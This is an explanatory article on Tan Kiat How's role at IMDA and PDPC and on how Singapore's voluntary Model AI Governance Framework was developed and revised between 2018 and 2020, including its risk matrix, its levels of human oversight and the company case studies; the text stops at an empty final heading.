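# Tan Kiat How at IMDA and the Origins of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework

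## Tan's post at IMDA and the start of AI governance work in 2018

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework is voluntary guidance for private organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) in their products or operations. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), two closely tied public bodies, issued it in January 2019. IMDA regulates and promotes the telecoms, media and technology industries, and PDPC enforces the country's data protection law. Tan Kiat How headed both at the time. The work behind the framework became public in June 2018, when the government announced an advisory council, a discussion paper and a university research programme.

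### Tan's career and dates in office

Tan is a computer engineer who spent close to 20 years in the public service. According to the biography on Singapore International Cyber Week's *Guest of Honour* page, he worked as an IT consultant at the Ministry of Education, held several posts at the Infocomm Development Authority (one of IMDA's two predecessors), and then headed the economic programmes department at the Ministry of Finance. His last job before IMDA was deputy secretary for cyber and technology at the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI), IMDA's parent ministry.

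Tan was chief executive of IMDA from 1 January 2017 to 20 June 2020, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *New Chief Executive appointed to Infocomm Media Development Authority* (2020). He was also Commissioner of the PDPC over the same period, so he held both posts from the June 2018 announcements through to the framework's second edition in January 2020. The two organisations that formed IMDA had legally merged before he arrived. The *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016* took effect on 1 October 2016, and Mobile World Live reported that Tan was succeeding an existing chief executive, Gabriel Lim. Although the ministry wrote that Tan joined "to lead the merger", his task was to integrate the two organisations.

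The ministry attributed his departure to "leadership renewal". In *Outgoing IMDA CEO Tan Kiat How tipped to run in East Coast*, the journalist Guan Zhen Tan (2020) reported that Tan Kiat How himself had spoken of "a short break" and a first child due in August, and predicted that he would stand for the ruling People's Action Party. The party introduced him as a candidate on 25 June, five days after he left office, and voters in the East Coast constituency elected him in July. He later told the party's magazine, Petir, that he and his wife had decided together that he could "make a difference for Singapore" in politics (*We are a party of strong values*, 2022). He is now a senior minister of state, a rank below full minister, in the digital and health ministries.

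### One agency that promotes and regulates

IMDA came out of the merger of a telecoms and technology agency with a media agency. In *Opening Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How for the Second Reading*, on a bill to amend the IMDA Act, Tan (2026) told Parliament that the agencies were merged because the lines between how companies produce content, how networks carry it and how people consume it had begun to blur, and the government wanted a single regulator and industry developer for both sectors. Section 5(1) of the IMDA Act includes both roles among the agency's functions, which include promoting the industry's competitiveness, regulating telecoms and media services, and promoting self-regulation "where suitable". The AI work of 2018 drew mostly on the first and third of these.

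Six months into the job, Tan defended IMDA's dual role as promoter and regulator. When an industry forum asked how the two roles fit together, he answered, "We don't see this as a contradiction." In the International Institute of Communications' *Q&A with Tan Kiat How* (2017), he argued that both roles rest on the same belief in competitive markets, and that IMDA should step in, in either role, only to fix market gaps or failures. His example was the national fibre broadband network. Open-access rules let rival retailers sell services over it, and a home could get a one-gigabit connection for under S$40 a month.

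The example suits his case because the rule that opened the market also served the customer. It does not address the harder situation in which protecting consumers would slow the adoption of a technology the agency is trying to spread. AI was a likely source of such conflicts. In the same interview, Tan put AI and big data first among four technologies that might be "game changers" for the economy, and pointed to a new national AI programme with funding of up to S$150 million.

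Parliament had shown little concern about the double role. In the August 2016 debate on the IMDA bill, an opposition member also wanted light-touch regulation and urged the minister to consider appointing people from the industry to the new authority's board (Workers' Party, 2016).

The PDPC dates from January 2013 and administers the *Personal Data Protection Act 2012*, whose stated purpose covers both the right of individuals to protect their data and the need of organisations to use it. Under section 5 of the Act, IMDA itself is the PDPC and has a Commissioner in that capacity. The Commissioner need not be IMDA's chief executive. Denise Wong, an assistant chief executive of IMDA, has been Commissioner since April 2026, according to PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026).

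As Commissioner, Tan could enforce a data protection statute that carried penalties. In IAPP's *A conversation with Singapore's newest data protection commissioner*, an interview for an association of privacy professionals from the start of his term, the interviewer asked about the large fines in European data protection law. Tan replied that a real change in organisations' behaviour was "likely to depend on how fervently breaches are enforced", or on how fervently companies believed the regulator enforced them. He thought help for smaller companies was equally important. These comments were about the data protection statute, and the AI guidance that followed carried no penalties.

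### The announcements of June 2018

S. Iswaran, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced the AI initiatives on 5 June 2018 at Innovfest Unbound, a technology conference. Most of his speech was about growing the digital economy. In *Speech by Mr S Iswaran, Minister for Communications and Information*, Iswaran (2018) argued that new technologies bring ethical problems as well as benefits, and that good regulation makes innovation possible "by building public trust".

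IMDA's fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018) describes three "interlinked" initiatives. An Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data would advise IMDA. A PDPC discussion paper would give the council something to work from. Singapore Management University, which had won a joint call for proposals from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, would run a five-year research programme on the legal, policy and ethical questions.

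*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore*, a set of slides by Yeong Zee Kin, then the PDPC's deputy commissioner, describes a fourth body that the minister did not mention. This was a roundtable of sector regulators and public agencies that would agree on common principles and coordinate rules for particular sectors "where necessary". According to the slides, the Advisory Council would also point out issues that might need legislation, so binding rules were still possible in 2018, though nobody proposed any.

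Tan explained the package seven weeks later to a conference of privacy professionals. In *Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC*, Tan (2018) argued that strict data protection laws may win a country a name for protecting consumers but stifle innovation. If a regulator stays silent, however, consumers who do not trust a technology will be slow to use it. Singapore believed in "a viable middle ground". Tan said it was not going further because the technology was still developing and businesses "have only just begun to explore" what to do with it. This reason for waiting gets weaker as the technology matures.

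### What the discussion paper proposed

PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018) is about fifteen pages long and is presented as a "preliminary analysis". It opens by calling for technology-neutral, "light-touch" governance of AI, so that premature rules do not distort the technology's development. Its two principles are that decisions AI makes or assists should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be human-centric, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm to individuals. The PDPC then turned these principles into a four-stage procedure for companies.

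A company first sets its objectives, chiefly being able to explain how its AI system works. The PDPC accepted that this may be impossible for some systems, such as neural networks, and asked companies to at least verify that those systems perform as expected within the technical and ethical limits set for them.

The second stage is a set of optional internal measures. Companies can assign responsibility for AI to particular departments, assess risks before deployment, keep records of where their data came from, test whether the system gives the same answer in the same situation, and log its inputs so that someone can later trace a decision.

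The third topic is dealings with customers, and the wording is cautious. Companies "should consider" telling people that AI was used in a decision, explaining the decision, and offering a way to have it reviewed. They should also consider letting people opt out of full automation, although the PDPC conceded that an opt-out might be inefficient, technically infeasible or commercially uncompetitive.

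In the final stage the company decides how much to leave to the machine, by weighing how likely harm to the customer is and how severe it would be. There are three options:

- Human-in-the-loop: the system suggests options and a person makes the final decision.
- Human-over-the-loop: a person has already made a choice and the system suggests how to carry it out, as when a driver enters a destination and the navigation system offers routes. The framework later came to describe this level as supervision by someone who can step in.
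- Human-out-of-the-loop: the system decides alone within limits that people have set, like a cleaning robot that plans its own path around no-go zones.

In the PDPC's worked example, harm is both likely and severe. The company may choose to keep a human in the loop and focus on repeatability and traceability. It may also conclude that it need not tell customers much about its internal processes because the decision is not automated. That conclusion is hard to defend, because an employee who relies on a system's suggestions can pass on its errors, and the customers with the most at stake would hear the least about how the company reached its decision.

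The paper left legal liability aside and created no duties. Lawyers at Baker & McKenzie's Singapore firm, writing for Conventus Law (2018), read it that way and expected the industry's response to determine how the regulator's light-touch view developed.

The PDPC had already heard from part of the industry. In the paper's acknowledgements, it thanks thirteen public bodies and programmes for feedback, along with Adobe, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Facebook, Microsoft, Symantec, the software trade group BSA, an association of data protection officers and one doctor. The list includes the Competition and Consumer Commission, a government agency, but no independent consumer group.

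### The Advisory Council

The minister appointed the council, and its first chairman was V.K. Rajah, a former attorney-general. Its mandate was to help IMDA consult companies' ethics boards and consumer advocates, to persuade investors to weigh ethics when funding AI businesses, and to help the government write standards, governance frameworks and codes of practice "for the voluntary adoption by the industry". It had no power to make or enforce rules.

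Iswaran announced the full membership on 30 August 2018. IMDA's official list, *Council Members of the Advisory Council on the Ethical use of AI*, has eleven names, including Rajah's. The table groups them by employer.

| Type of organisation | Members |
|---|---|
| Large AI suppliers | Jenni Aldrich (Google), Andreas Ebert (Microsoft), Sara Yu Siying (Alibaba) |
| Investors | Amit Anand (Jungle Ventures), Chia Song Hwee (Temasek International) |
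| Other companies | Piyush Gupta (the bank DBS), Chen Wei (Social Credits), Hamidah Aidillah Mustafa (Parrot Social) |
| University and public research bodies | Chan Heng Chee (Singapore University of Technology and Design), Peter Ho (National Supercomputing Centre) |
| Legal practice | V.K. Rajah (Essex Court Chambers Duxton), chairman |

Eight of the council's eleven members worked for companies or investment firms. This made practical sense because voluntary codes have no effect unless companies adopt them, and companies are more likely to adopt codes their peers helped write. Tan was open about this purpose in his July speech, where he called the council a "barometer of business needs and ground sentiments". The suppliers also knew the technology far better than most of their customers.

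Google, Microsoft and Alibaba had a direct interest in the outcome. They sell AI services to the kind of company that the guidance would address, and they stood to gain from voluntary codes and from codes that put the work on companies deploying AI rather than on those supplying it. IMDA's public accounts of the council do not record who argued for what, so it is unknown how far the three companies pressed these interests. The light-touch position appeared in the PDPC's paper in June, almost three months before IMDA named the council's members, so the council cannot have originated it. Microsoft, however, had commented on that paper before joining the council.

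Consumers had a weaker presence on the council than suppliers, which had seats. In its August release, IMDA (2018) said the members included "advocates of social and consumer interests" but did not identify them, and nobody is listed as representing a consumer association. The release also said the council could call on outside representatives of consumers and civil society.

The council first met on 30 November 2018. It discussed the PDPC's paper, and members made "many suggestions" for improving the draft framework, but IMDA's *Inaugural Meeting of Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI* (2018) does not describe any of them. The one request on record is for wider consultation on the draft. The first edition was due out in January, so the council had about two months after the meeting to influence it.

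### Who did what

Iswaran provided the political authority by announcing the programme, appointing the council and naming its members. The politician IMDA quoted on the first meeting was Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state, who also appears with the members in the official photograph. Rajah chaired the council. Yeong was an assistant chief executive of IMDA, in charge of its data innovation and protection group, and deputy commissioner of the PDPC. He was therefore directly responsible for the subject, but the discussion paper lists no author and nothing in it establishes that he wrote it.

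Tan was formally responsible, since he led both the body that the council advised and the body that produced the paper. His personal part is much less clear. The ministry's 2020 release credits him with having "guided PDPC's development" of the framework. PDPC's *New Commissioner for Personal Data Protection Commission* (2020) repeats the sentence almost word for word, so the two notices, both written to mark his departure, count as one source. His official biography, Parliament of Singapore's *Tan Kiat How*, goes a little further and says he championed the ethical use of AI. None of the three mentions a particular decision, draft or meeting. IMDA's account of the council's first meeting does not mention Tan, so it is unclear whether he attended.

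The July 2018 speech is the best evidence of Tan's involvement that year. It shows that he publicly argued for the approach as head of the PDPC. However, Yeong's slides use the same investment figures from the consultancy McKinsey and the same image of the council as a barometer. Both men were evidently working from shared agency material, so the phrases cannot safely be credited to either. In a later interview with Petir, Tan described the civil servant's job modestly, saying that public servants should be "focused on the implementation and proposing the policy options".

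## The 2019 framework and how Tan explained it

S. Iswaran, the communications minister, announced the first edition of the Model Framework on 23 January 2019 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. PDPC's *A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Public Consultation* (2019) invited organisations to try out the measures and send comments by 30 June. IMDA called the text a "living document" that would develop as companies used it, and described it as the first in Asia to give the private sector detailed, ready-to-implement guidance.

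In IMDA's *Transcript of Interview with Minister S Iswaran at the World Economic Forum* (2019), Iswaran gave two reasons for launching the framework at Davos. The meeting brings together business and government leaders, so Singapore could strengthen its reputation for forward-looking policy and collect comments from abroad. The Forum had also helped develop the framework, through its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and could pass it on to companies. On the same day, IMDA announced that it and the centre would write a "measurement matrix", which the framework lacked, to help regulators and certification bodies anywhere judge whether a company deploys AI responsibly.

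Iswaran stressed that the framework was "not a set of prescriptive rules", because AI was "too new and too nascent" for firm ones. He left open the possibility of rules later, saying that working with companies would help the government understand the technology and what might eventually become rules and regulations. The PDPC's deputy commissioner was more definite, telling a forum in Nanjing that May that Singapore saw no need for laws on AI in general (Yeong, 2019, *Keynote Speech by Deputy Commissioner, Mr Yeong Zee Kin*). He expected sector-specific laws to deal with questions such as who is responsible when a driverless vehicle hits a stationary bus.

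The interviewer in Davos also asked whether the framework would put companies off Singapore. Iswaran thought not, since industry had helped shape it and should find most of it "well within the bounds" of what companies already considered important. Guidance that companies already agree with, however, is less likely to change what they do. The acknowledgements in PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* support his claim that industry helped shape the framework. The PDPC thanked nineteen organisations for feedback, all of them companies or industry and professional associations, and three of them (DBS, Microsoft and Temasek) also had people on the Advisory Council.

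### Scope and principles

The guidance is for organisations that deploy AI at scale, such as a bank that uses it to process loan applications or a company that runs a ride-hailing app. It does not cover a firm whose office software gains an AI feature in an update. AI suppliers have a minor role, and a company that cannot explain how a system works should ask its supplier for help. The PDPC wrote the measures for any sector and any type of AI, and told companies to adopt whichever elements were relevant to them, so a company can use part of the framework and still say that it follows it.

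The framework keeps the discussion paper's two principles, that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI solutions should be human-centric. The PDPC now conceded that nobody can achieve perfect explainability, transparency and fairness, but asked companies to strive for them. It also strengthened the human-centric principle by making people's well-being and safety primary considerations in design, development and deployment.

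The PDPC did not want to add another list of ethical principles to the many that already existed. It thought those lists shared a common core, with less central principles varying by culture, jurisdiction and industry. Instead, it advised each company to write down its own principles, with help from a glossary of values at the back of the document, and build them into its existing risk management structures. It also advised companies to consider a solution that does not use AI if the cost of deploying AI ethically would exceed the expected benefits.

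### Responsibility inside the company

The framework has four areas: internal governance, the choice of a decision-making model, operations management and customer relations. Internal governance comes first because someone has to be responsible for the later decisions. The PDPC asked companies to make suitable staff or departments responsible for each stage of deployment, and to give them training and resources. Their work includes assessing who is most vulnerable to a system's mistakes, monitoring models in use and making sure problems reach the right level of management. When key staff leave, they should hand over what they know.

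Companies can do much of this through existing risk committees and ethics boards. The PDPC considered support from top management and the board "crucial" but asked for only "some or all" of the listed features.

### How a company chooses the level of human involvement

Before deployment, the company states what it wants from AI, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and weighs that aim against the risks. It then rates the probability and severity of harm to the individual, as in the discussion paper, but now places the result in a matrix with four cells, since each rating is either high or low. The PDPC set no numerical thresholds and let the company define harm, because the harm from a wrong medical diagnosis differs greatly from the harm from a wrong clothing recommendation. The company uses the rating to choose one of the discussion paper's three levels, which the PDPC now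 defined more fully.

| Level | Who decides | The PDPC's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | The system recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts | A doctor uses AI to find possible diagnoses, then makes the final decision |
| Human-over-the-loop | The system runs, and a person can adjust its parameters as it does so | A driver changes the settings of a navigation system during a trip because of congestion |
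| Human-out-of-the-loop | The system decides, and nobody can override it | A shop's system recommends products automatically |

The document works through one case, an online shop that wants to automate its food recommendations using customers' browsing and purchase histories. The shop defines harm as recommending products that do not meet a customer's perceived needs. The severity of harm is low because customers still decide what to buy, and its probability depends on how good the system is. The shop chooses human-out-of-the-loop because the severity is low, regardless of the probability.

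The PDPC added that the system might keep promoting sugary drinks to certain customers at a time of growing concern about diabetes, in which case the shop should consider adjusting the model to promote them less. The PDPC offered this as a reason for regular review. The example also shows how much the assessment depends on its first step, in which the company that hopes to profit from the system defines harm. A shop that had counted damage to health as a harm might have rated the severity higher from the start.

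Yeong used travel insurance to show where the line might fall in a more serious case. Automatic approval of applications for cover is "probably harmless", he said, but the same approach is probably unsuitable when the insurer assesses a claim from a customer injured on holiday. He did not take the claim through the matrix. The following steps do so as an illustration and are not an official example:

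1. The insurer defines the harm as wrongly refusing or underpaying a valid claim.
2. It rates the severity as high, because an injured customer could be left with large medical bills.
3. It estimates the probability by comparing the system's decisions on past claims with those of experienced staff. Suppose errors are rare. The use then falls in the cell for high severity and low probability.
4. It chooses human-in-the-loop. The system recommends an outcome and shows which factors it weighed, and a claims officer decides.

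The fourth step requires judgement, because the PDPC did not assign a level to either of the high-severity cells in the matrix. It gave more specific guidance only for safety-critical systems, where a person should be able to take control or, if that is not possible, shut the system down safely. An insurer could follow the method while letting the system pay simple claims by itself and sending only the refusals to staff.

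Remolina and Seah (2019) described the method more strictly in *How to address the AI Governance discussion?*, a paper from the university centre that ran the government-funded research programme. They wrote that severe harm calls for more human involvement, which is a fair reading of the framework. They also wrote that a human should always make the final decision in matters of life and death, which goes further than the PDPC did.

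The levels are also less distinct in practice than in the table. In an annex to the first edition, the health technology company UCARE.AI presented its system for estimating hospital bills before admission, which four Singapore hospitals were using. The company acknowledged possible concerns about a human-out-of-the-loop system but also listed a manual override for shutting the algorithms down. That override is hard to reconcile with the PDPC's definition of the level, which excludes human override.

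### Data, models and customers

The section on operations management is the longest of the four. The PDPC asked companies to keep records of their data sources, as the discussion paper had suggested, to check that their data is accurate and complete, and to look for bias. For instance, a training set of only Asian faces is unrepresentative if the system will be used on a population that includes non-Asian people. The PDPC also asked companies to train and test a model on different data and, where applicable, to check whether it systematically favours or disadvantages any demographic group.

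Companies should also be able to explain what their models do. The best explanation for a customer may be a comparison. For example, a rejected borrower might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if their average debt had been 15% lower. If a system is too opaque to explain, the company can use the repeatability tests from the discussion paper instead. The PDPC now warned that these tests are not an equivalent alternative. The warning is justified, because a system can consistently repeat an unfair decision. The PDPC also accepted that companies may withhold details that would reveal trade secrets or help fraudsters avoid detection.

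Test conditions should resemble those in which the system will work. The PDPC's example is a warehouse robot that learns to avoid people. If everyone in the tests wears a white lab coat, the robot may fail to recognise a worker in a coloured shirt as someone to avoid. Monitoring and adjustment continue after deployment.

Under the fourth area, customer relations, companies should tell customers in general terms whether a product or service uses AI. In the discussion paper, this was only something to consider. Companies should also have a policy on explanations and a channel for customers to ask questions and correct their personal data. They can still choose whether to offer an opt-out, but those that don't should consider other forms of recourse, such as a review of the decision.

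The PDPC thought it reasonable for a person to review a fully automated decision on request if it materially affected the customer. But if an employee had confirmed the system's recommendation before it took effect, the PDPC regarded the decision as already reviewed and "no different than a non-AI decision". This distinction is questionable, because the injured traveller in the illustration could have a weaker case for a review than someone whose claim was refused automatically, even if the claims officer had approved the recommendation with little thought.

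### What the first edition leaves out

The framework sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Existing law still applies, and adopting the framework does not excuse a breach. However, the PDPC wrote that adoption would help a company demonstrate accountable data practices. *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) classifies the approach as "quasi-regulation", in which a government influences what businesses do without making formal rules.

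The framework also doesn't require a company to tell the PDPC that it uses AI, publish its risk assessment or notify anyone when a system causes harm. The company should keep internal records, which would help it answer any questions from a regulator.

Companies assess their own work under the framework, and outside checks appear only in an annex on algorithm audits, which examine how a model actually operates. These audits take place when a regulator with authority over the company asks for one, or when a supplier helps a customer respond to such a request. Even then, the PDPC advised first considering whether the information already available was enough, and weighing the time and expense of an audit against the expected benefits.

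The PDPC left several more subjects to the university research centre or other forums: legal liability, intellectual property, the effects of AI on jobs and competition, and the danger of the technology reaching "the wrong people". It also excluded catastrophic failure after a cyberattack on a company that depends heavily on AI.

The framework does not deal with risks from the most capable AI models. The PDPC was writing in 2019 about systems that score, predict and recommend, and its matrix measures harm to the person a company makes a decision about. The PDPC did note that some risks appear only at group level, as when many investors follow the same stock-picking algorithm and make the market more volatile. But if a general-purpose model helped a user plan a cyberattack, the matrix would not cover the victims, because the company had made no decision about them. Much of the work of preventing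 such harm would fall to the model's developer, whom the framework barely addresses. Allen and colleagues describe IMDA's 2024 framework for generative AI as an expansion of one that covered "Traditional AI".

### Tan's explanation in 2019

Tan was not prominent at the launch. Iswaran signed the foreword, and IMDA's release quoted Rajah and a World Economic Forum director but not Tan, IMDA's chief executive. His explanation appeared on 4 March in *Singapore’s AI governance framework aimed at human-centric solutions* (Sidhu and Azmi, 2019), an article in the technology publication Digital News Asia. He said the aim was not "a conceptual or philosophical argument" but "a framework that the industry can use". The difficulty, he added, was that "ethics boils down to values from different social and cultural contexts".

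Both remarks fit the document, which offers procedures and leaves companies to supply much of the ethics. Cultural differences between societies are a good reason to doubt that one code could suit the whole world, but a weaker reason to prefer voluntary guidance to binding rules within Singapore, which already has a single data protection law for its private sector. Because the framework relies on each company's values, two insurers could also treat the same claimant differently and both be following it. A practical document cannot avoid the philosophical argument altogether, since a shop deciding whether sugary drinks count as a harm is making a philosophical judgement.

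Sidhu and Azmi also reported that 56% of executives in Asia thought governments should regulate AI. The figure came from MIT Technology Review's *Asia's AI agenda*, a research series that IMDA helped to sponsor and whose first report drew on a survey of 871 senior executives based in Asia. MIT Technology Review gives the figure as 55% in the series' fourth report, on ethics. The survey covered the region, not just Singapore, and "government-regulated" could mean anything from a disclosure rule to a licence. Respondents may also have been content with voluntary guidance as a first step. Even so, more than half of these business leaders were willing to accept some kind of regulation, although Tan had argued in 2018 that strict laws can stifle innovation.

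Tan returned to the subject on 19 June, when he opened ConnecTechAsia, a regional trade event for telecoms, media and technology. He highlighted three topics: AI, cross-border data and 5G networks. In *Opening Address by Mr Tan Kiat How*, Tan (2019) said that regulators often face "difficult trade-offs" between giving industry room to develop new services and protecting users' interests and society's trust. This was franker than his 2017 interview, in which he saw no contradiction between promoting an industry and regulating it. He presented the Model Framework as one response to the trade-off, but did not explain how to settle cases where the two aims conflict.

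He then said that Singapore could not do this work alone and that the partnership with the World Economic Forum would bring a global perspective. He also mentioned that Singapore had won a prize for its work on ethics at a United Nations forum on the information society. His description of the framework closely follows IMDA's January release, including the claim that it was the first in Asia to offer "readily implementable" guidance. The speech is therefore weaker evidence of his own thinking than his March remarks.

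## Public comments, the 2020 edition and the evidence of use

The PDPC's consultation on the first edition also drew criticism from outside industry. A detailed example is the Non-Profit Working Group on AI's *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (26 June 2019). Seven of its nine contributors belonged to the Singapore branches of DataKind, a charity that applies data science to social problems, or Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. Another worked at the government-funded university centre studying AI governance. The group met over three months, annotated the framework paragraph by paragraph and put the result online.

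### What the working group asked for

The group supported baseline guidance for companies but thought the PDPC had drawn it too narrowly. In the section on human involvement, the PDPC assumed that AI makes decisions, which poorly describes a chatbot or an image generator. In the section on operations, it assumed that AI learns from data, which leaves out expert systems that apply rules written by people. The group proposed a definition of AI that included "content generation". Besides the unfair refusal of a loan or a job, it also wanted the PDPC to cover harms of representation, such as a voice system that understands only American or British accents.

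The working group found the principle of human-centric AI too vague to use. A company that understood smokers well enough to sell them more cigarettes could call its system human-centric. The group asked for principles concrete enough to measure. It also suggested that the PDPC collect sample data and decisions from companies to check compliance, which would have moved the voluntary guidance closer to supervision.

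The group was also unimpressed by UCARE.AI's account of its hospital bill estimates, the only worked company example in the first edition. UCARE.AI had argued that automation reduces human bias. The group replied that almost any automated system could make the same claim, and that bias in the training data can survive automation. It also noted that the company had not named anyone as responsible for the system.

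The group challenged the PDPC's view that, for customers' right to a review, a decision approved by an employee was no different from one made without AI. The system chooses which options the employee sees, and the employee might have thought of others without it. The group thought the answer should depend on whether the system was explainable and whether the employee had understood it. This test is better than the PDPC's because it separates real human judgement from routine approval.

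On the framework's overall approach, the group urged the PDPC to consult academics and civil society as well as companies and trade bodies, perhaps through citizen juries. It also warned that companies are less likely to follow the guidance if they believe their rivals are ignoring it and rushing to market. To address this, it suggested meetings where companies could show one another that they intended to comply. It listed AI research itself, including the pursuit of artificial general intelligence "misaligned with human values", among the subjects for later work.

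### What changed in the second edition

The PDPC dated the second edition 21 January 2020, and Iswaran announced it at Davos the next day. The PDPC thanked 38 organisations and groups for feedback, twice as many as before. They included the Non-Profit Working Group on AI but no consumer association. The PDPC did not credit particular changes to particular commenters, so a match between a request and a change suggests influence but does not prove it.

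The 2020 edition kept the four areas of guidance and added company examples to each. Internal governance changed least. The PDPC added training for staff who deal with an AI system without running it, such as salespeople, so that they know when to alert an expert. It did not adopt the working group's request for confidential reporting channels and protection for employees who use them.

The PDPC renamed "Determining AI Decision-Making Model" as "Determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making". The new title was closer to the working group's proposal, "Assessing Risk and Calibrating Human Oversight", but kept the focus on decisions. The main clarification was to human-over-the-loop. In the 2019 edition, this level "allows humans to adjust parameters during the execution of the algorithm", which could have applied to any system with adjustable settings. The 2020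 edition describes a safeguard, in which the person has "a monitoring or supervisory role" and can take control if the model fails or something unexpected happens.

The PDPC also explained that, besides the probability and severity of harm, companies choosing a level of human involvement may consider whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, and whether involving people is feasible. One of the new examples was the ride-hailing company Grab, which keeps humans out of the loop partly because nobody could review its more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. This is an easy case because poor allocations also do little harm. Impracticality is a weaker reason for removing people when mistakes are serious, as they can be in high-speed trading and driverless vehicles, the PDPC's own examples of impractical human involvement. The PDPC still did not assign a level to the high-severity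 cells of its harm matrix.

The PDPC cut a useful warning about sugary drinks from its online shop example and kept only a general reminder to review the system as social norms change.

The largest additions were in operations management, where the PDPC introduced three measures:

- Robustness is a system's ability to cope with errors and unexpected input. Companies can test it with foreseeable mistakes or, for higher-risk features, with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail.
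- Reproducibility means that an independent team can get the same results by following the company's documentation. The first edition's "repeatability" covered only consistency within the company.
- Auditability is a system's readiness for an assessment of its algorithms, data and design.

The PDPC partly met the working group's request for guidance on adversarial attacks by covering robustness, although it still excluded catastrophic failure caused by cyberattacks. It considered explainability, robustness and regular tuning essential enough for companies to include, to varying extents, in deployment. It placed reproducibility, auditability and traceability among the measures that need more resources and suit particular features or situations. In 2019, it had treated traceability, like explainability, as one of three main ways to make algorithms transparent.

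A new example from pymetrics, which sells software for assessing job applicants, adds a numerical test to the fairness guidance. The company applies the "four-fifths rule" from US employment practice, under which the selection rate for a protected group must be at least 80% of the rate for the majority group. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the model selects 50 men, it must select at least 40 women. The working group wanted this kind of measurable standard, but the PDPC presented it as one company's practice and did not recommend it to others.

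The request for a wider scope mostly failed. The PDPC now described the framework as mainly applicable to machine learning. In the foreword, Iswaran cited GPT-2, an early text generator, as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. But the revised definition of AI lists prediction, recommendation and classification as examples of AI output and does not mention generated content.

The PDPC renamed "Customer relationship management" to "Stakeholder interaction and communication". It added advice on what consumers need to know at each stage of using a product, and a list of information companies may need from their AI suppliers, including the types of training data and the safeguards against bias. The working group had raised the problem of responsibility being split among several suppliers. The PDPC also deleted the sentence that treated a decision approved by an employee as already reviewed, so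 the framework no longer rules out a further review of such decisions.

Alongside these additions, the PDPC softened many of its recommendations, which its own summary of changes does not mention.

| Subject | First edition, 2019 | Second edition, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and internal controls | "should be implemented" | Organisations "can consider implementing" them |
| Continual review of risks | Organisations "should" do it | "it is desirable" |
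| A person able to take over a safety-critical system | Organisations "should ensure" it | "it would be prudent" |
| Telling customers that AI is in use | Organisations "should provide general information" | They "are encouraged to provide" it |

The framework was voluntary in both years, so the change has no legal effect, but it makes it harder to show that a company has fallen short.

### How the self-assessment guide works

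The Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO) came out alongside the second edition. IMDA and the PDPC wrote it with the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and the Forum published it as the *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020). Tan signed one of the two forewords. He called for "putting principles into operations" and wrote that the work was at an early stage, "with many more questions than answers".

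The guide has five sections, one on the purpose of using AI and one for each area of the framework. It pairs questions with practices to consider. An early question is whether the organisation has "defined a clear purpose" for the AI system. Later questions cover whether it assessed the impact on the people affected and then chose a suitable level of human involvement. One suggested practice is to set a confidence threshold and have staff review any result that falls below it.

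Some questions are labelled "Relevant only in limited scenarios", and the guide tells companies not to attempt every practice. The instructions include no score or pass mark. They also let companies consider operating costs and customer experience when deciding how much human involvement to have, and both can be reasons to have less. An honest company could use the questions to find gaps, but two companies with very different standards could give the same answers.

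The guide goes further than the framework in one place, where it suggests testing a model's error rates on "different subgroups of the target population", the working group's exact words. However, it lists this test among the alternatives for systems that a company cannot explain, although explainable systems can also make more mistakes about one group than another.

IMDA presented ISAGO as the result of its collaboration with the Forum. The collaboration was originally meant to produce a "measurement matrix" for regulators and certification bodies. ISAGO is mainly a tool for companies to assess themselves, though outside professionals can also use it to assess a company. The AI Verify Foundation, which develops AI testing tools, still directs companies to the guide in *Where is your organisation on your responsible AI journey* (2024).

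### What companies reported

The third document of January 2020 was the PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, with accounts from eight organisations: Callsign, DBS, HSBC, MSD, Ngee Ann Polytechnic, Omada Health, UCARE.AI and Visa. According to the PDPC, they had "either implemented or aligned" their practices with the framework, a description that could include organisations that had changed nothing.

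DBS, which also had a seat on the Advisory Council, described a model for detecting money laundering. The bank's existing system produced false alarms that staff had to check, and DBS wanted AI to filter them. DBS trained the model on about 8,000 alerts from one year and tested it on about 4,500 others. It then ran the model alongside the old system for four months, on about 4,600 more alerts. An internal committee assessed the model, the head of the legal and compliance group approved it, and a machine learning team now monitors it monthly.

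Nobody reviews an alert that the model rates as very likely false. Staff check the less certain alerts and examine high-risk ones in detail. DBS called this human-over-the-loop, but for the alerts nobody reviews, it is closer to human-out-of-the-loop. The monthly checks might reveal a general decline in accuracy but could miss a single criminal transfer.

DBS reported that the approach saved considerable time. The case study does not include the number of false alarms removed or suspicious transactions missed. The model took almost two years to develop and test, so the project must have begun well before the first edition came out. The framework may have shaped the project's later stages, or given DBS a way to describe controls it had already planned.

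HSBC kept humans in the loop for loan applications and had a detailed system for managing the risks of its models, but it had built that system on guidance from US banking regulators. Financial regulation is at least as likely as the PDPC's voluntary guidance to explain both banks' caution.

The pharmaceutical company MSD used AI to predict which employees might leave. To reduce bias, it excluded features such as gender and ethnicity from the model. The working group had warned that this may not prevent discrimination, because other data can stand in for the missing attributes. The PDPC also cautioned in the framework that removing attributes too early makes bias harder to find.

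### How strong is the evidence of use?

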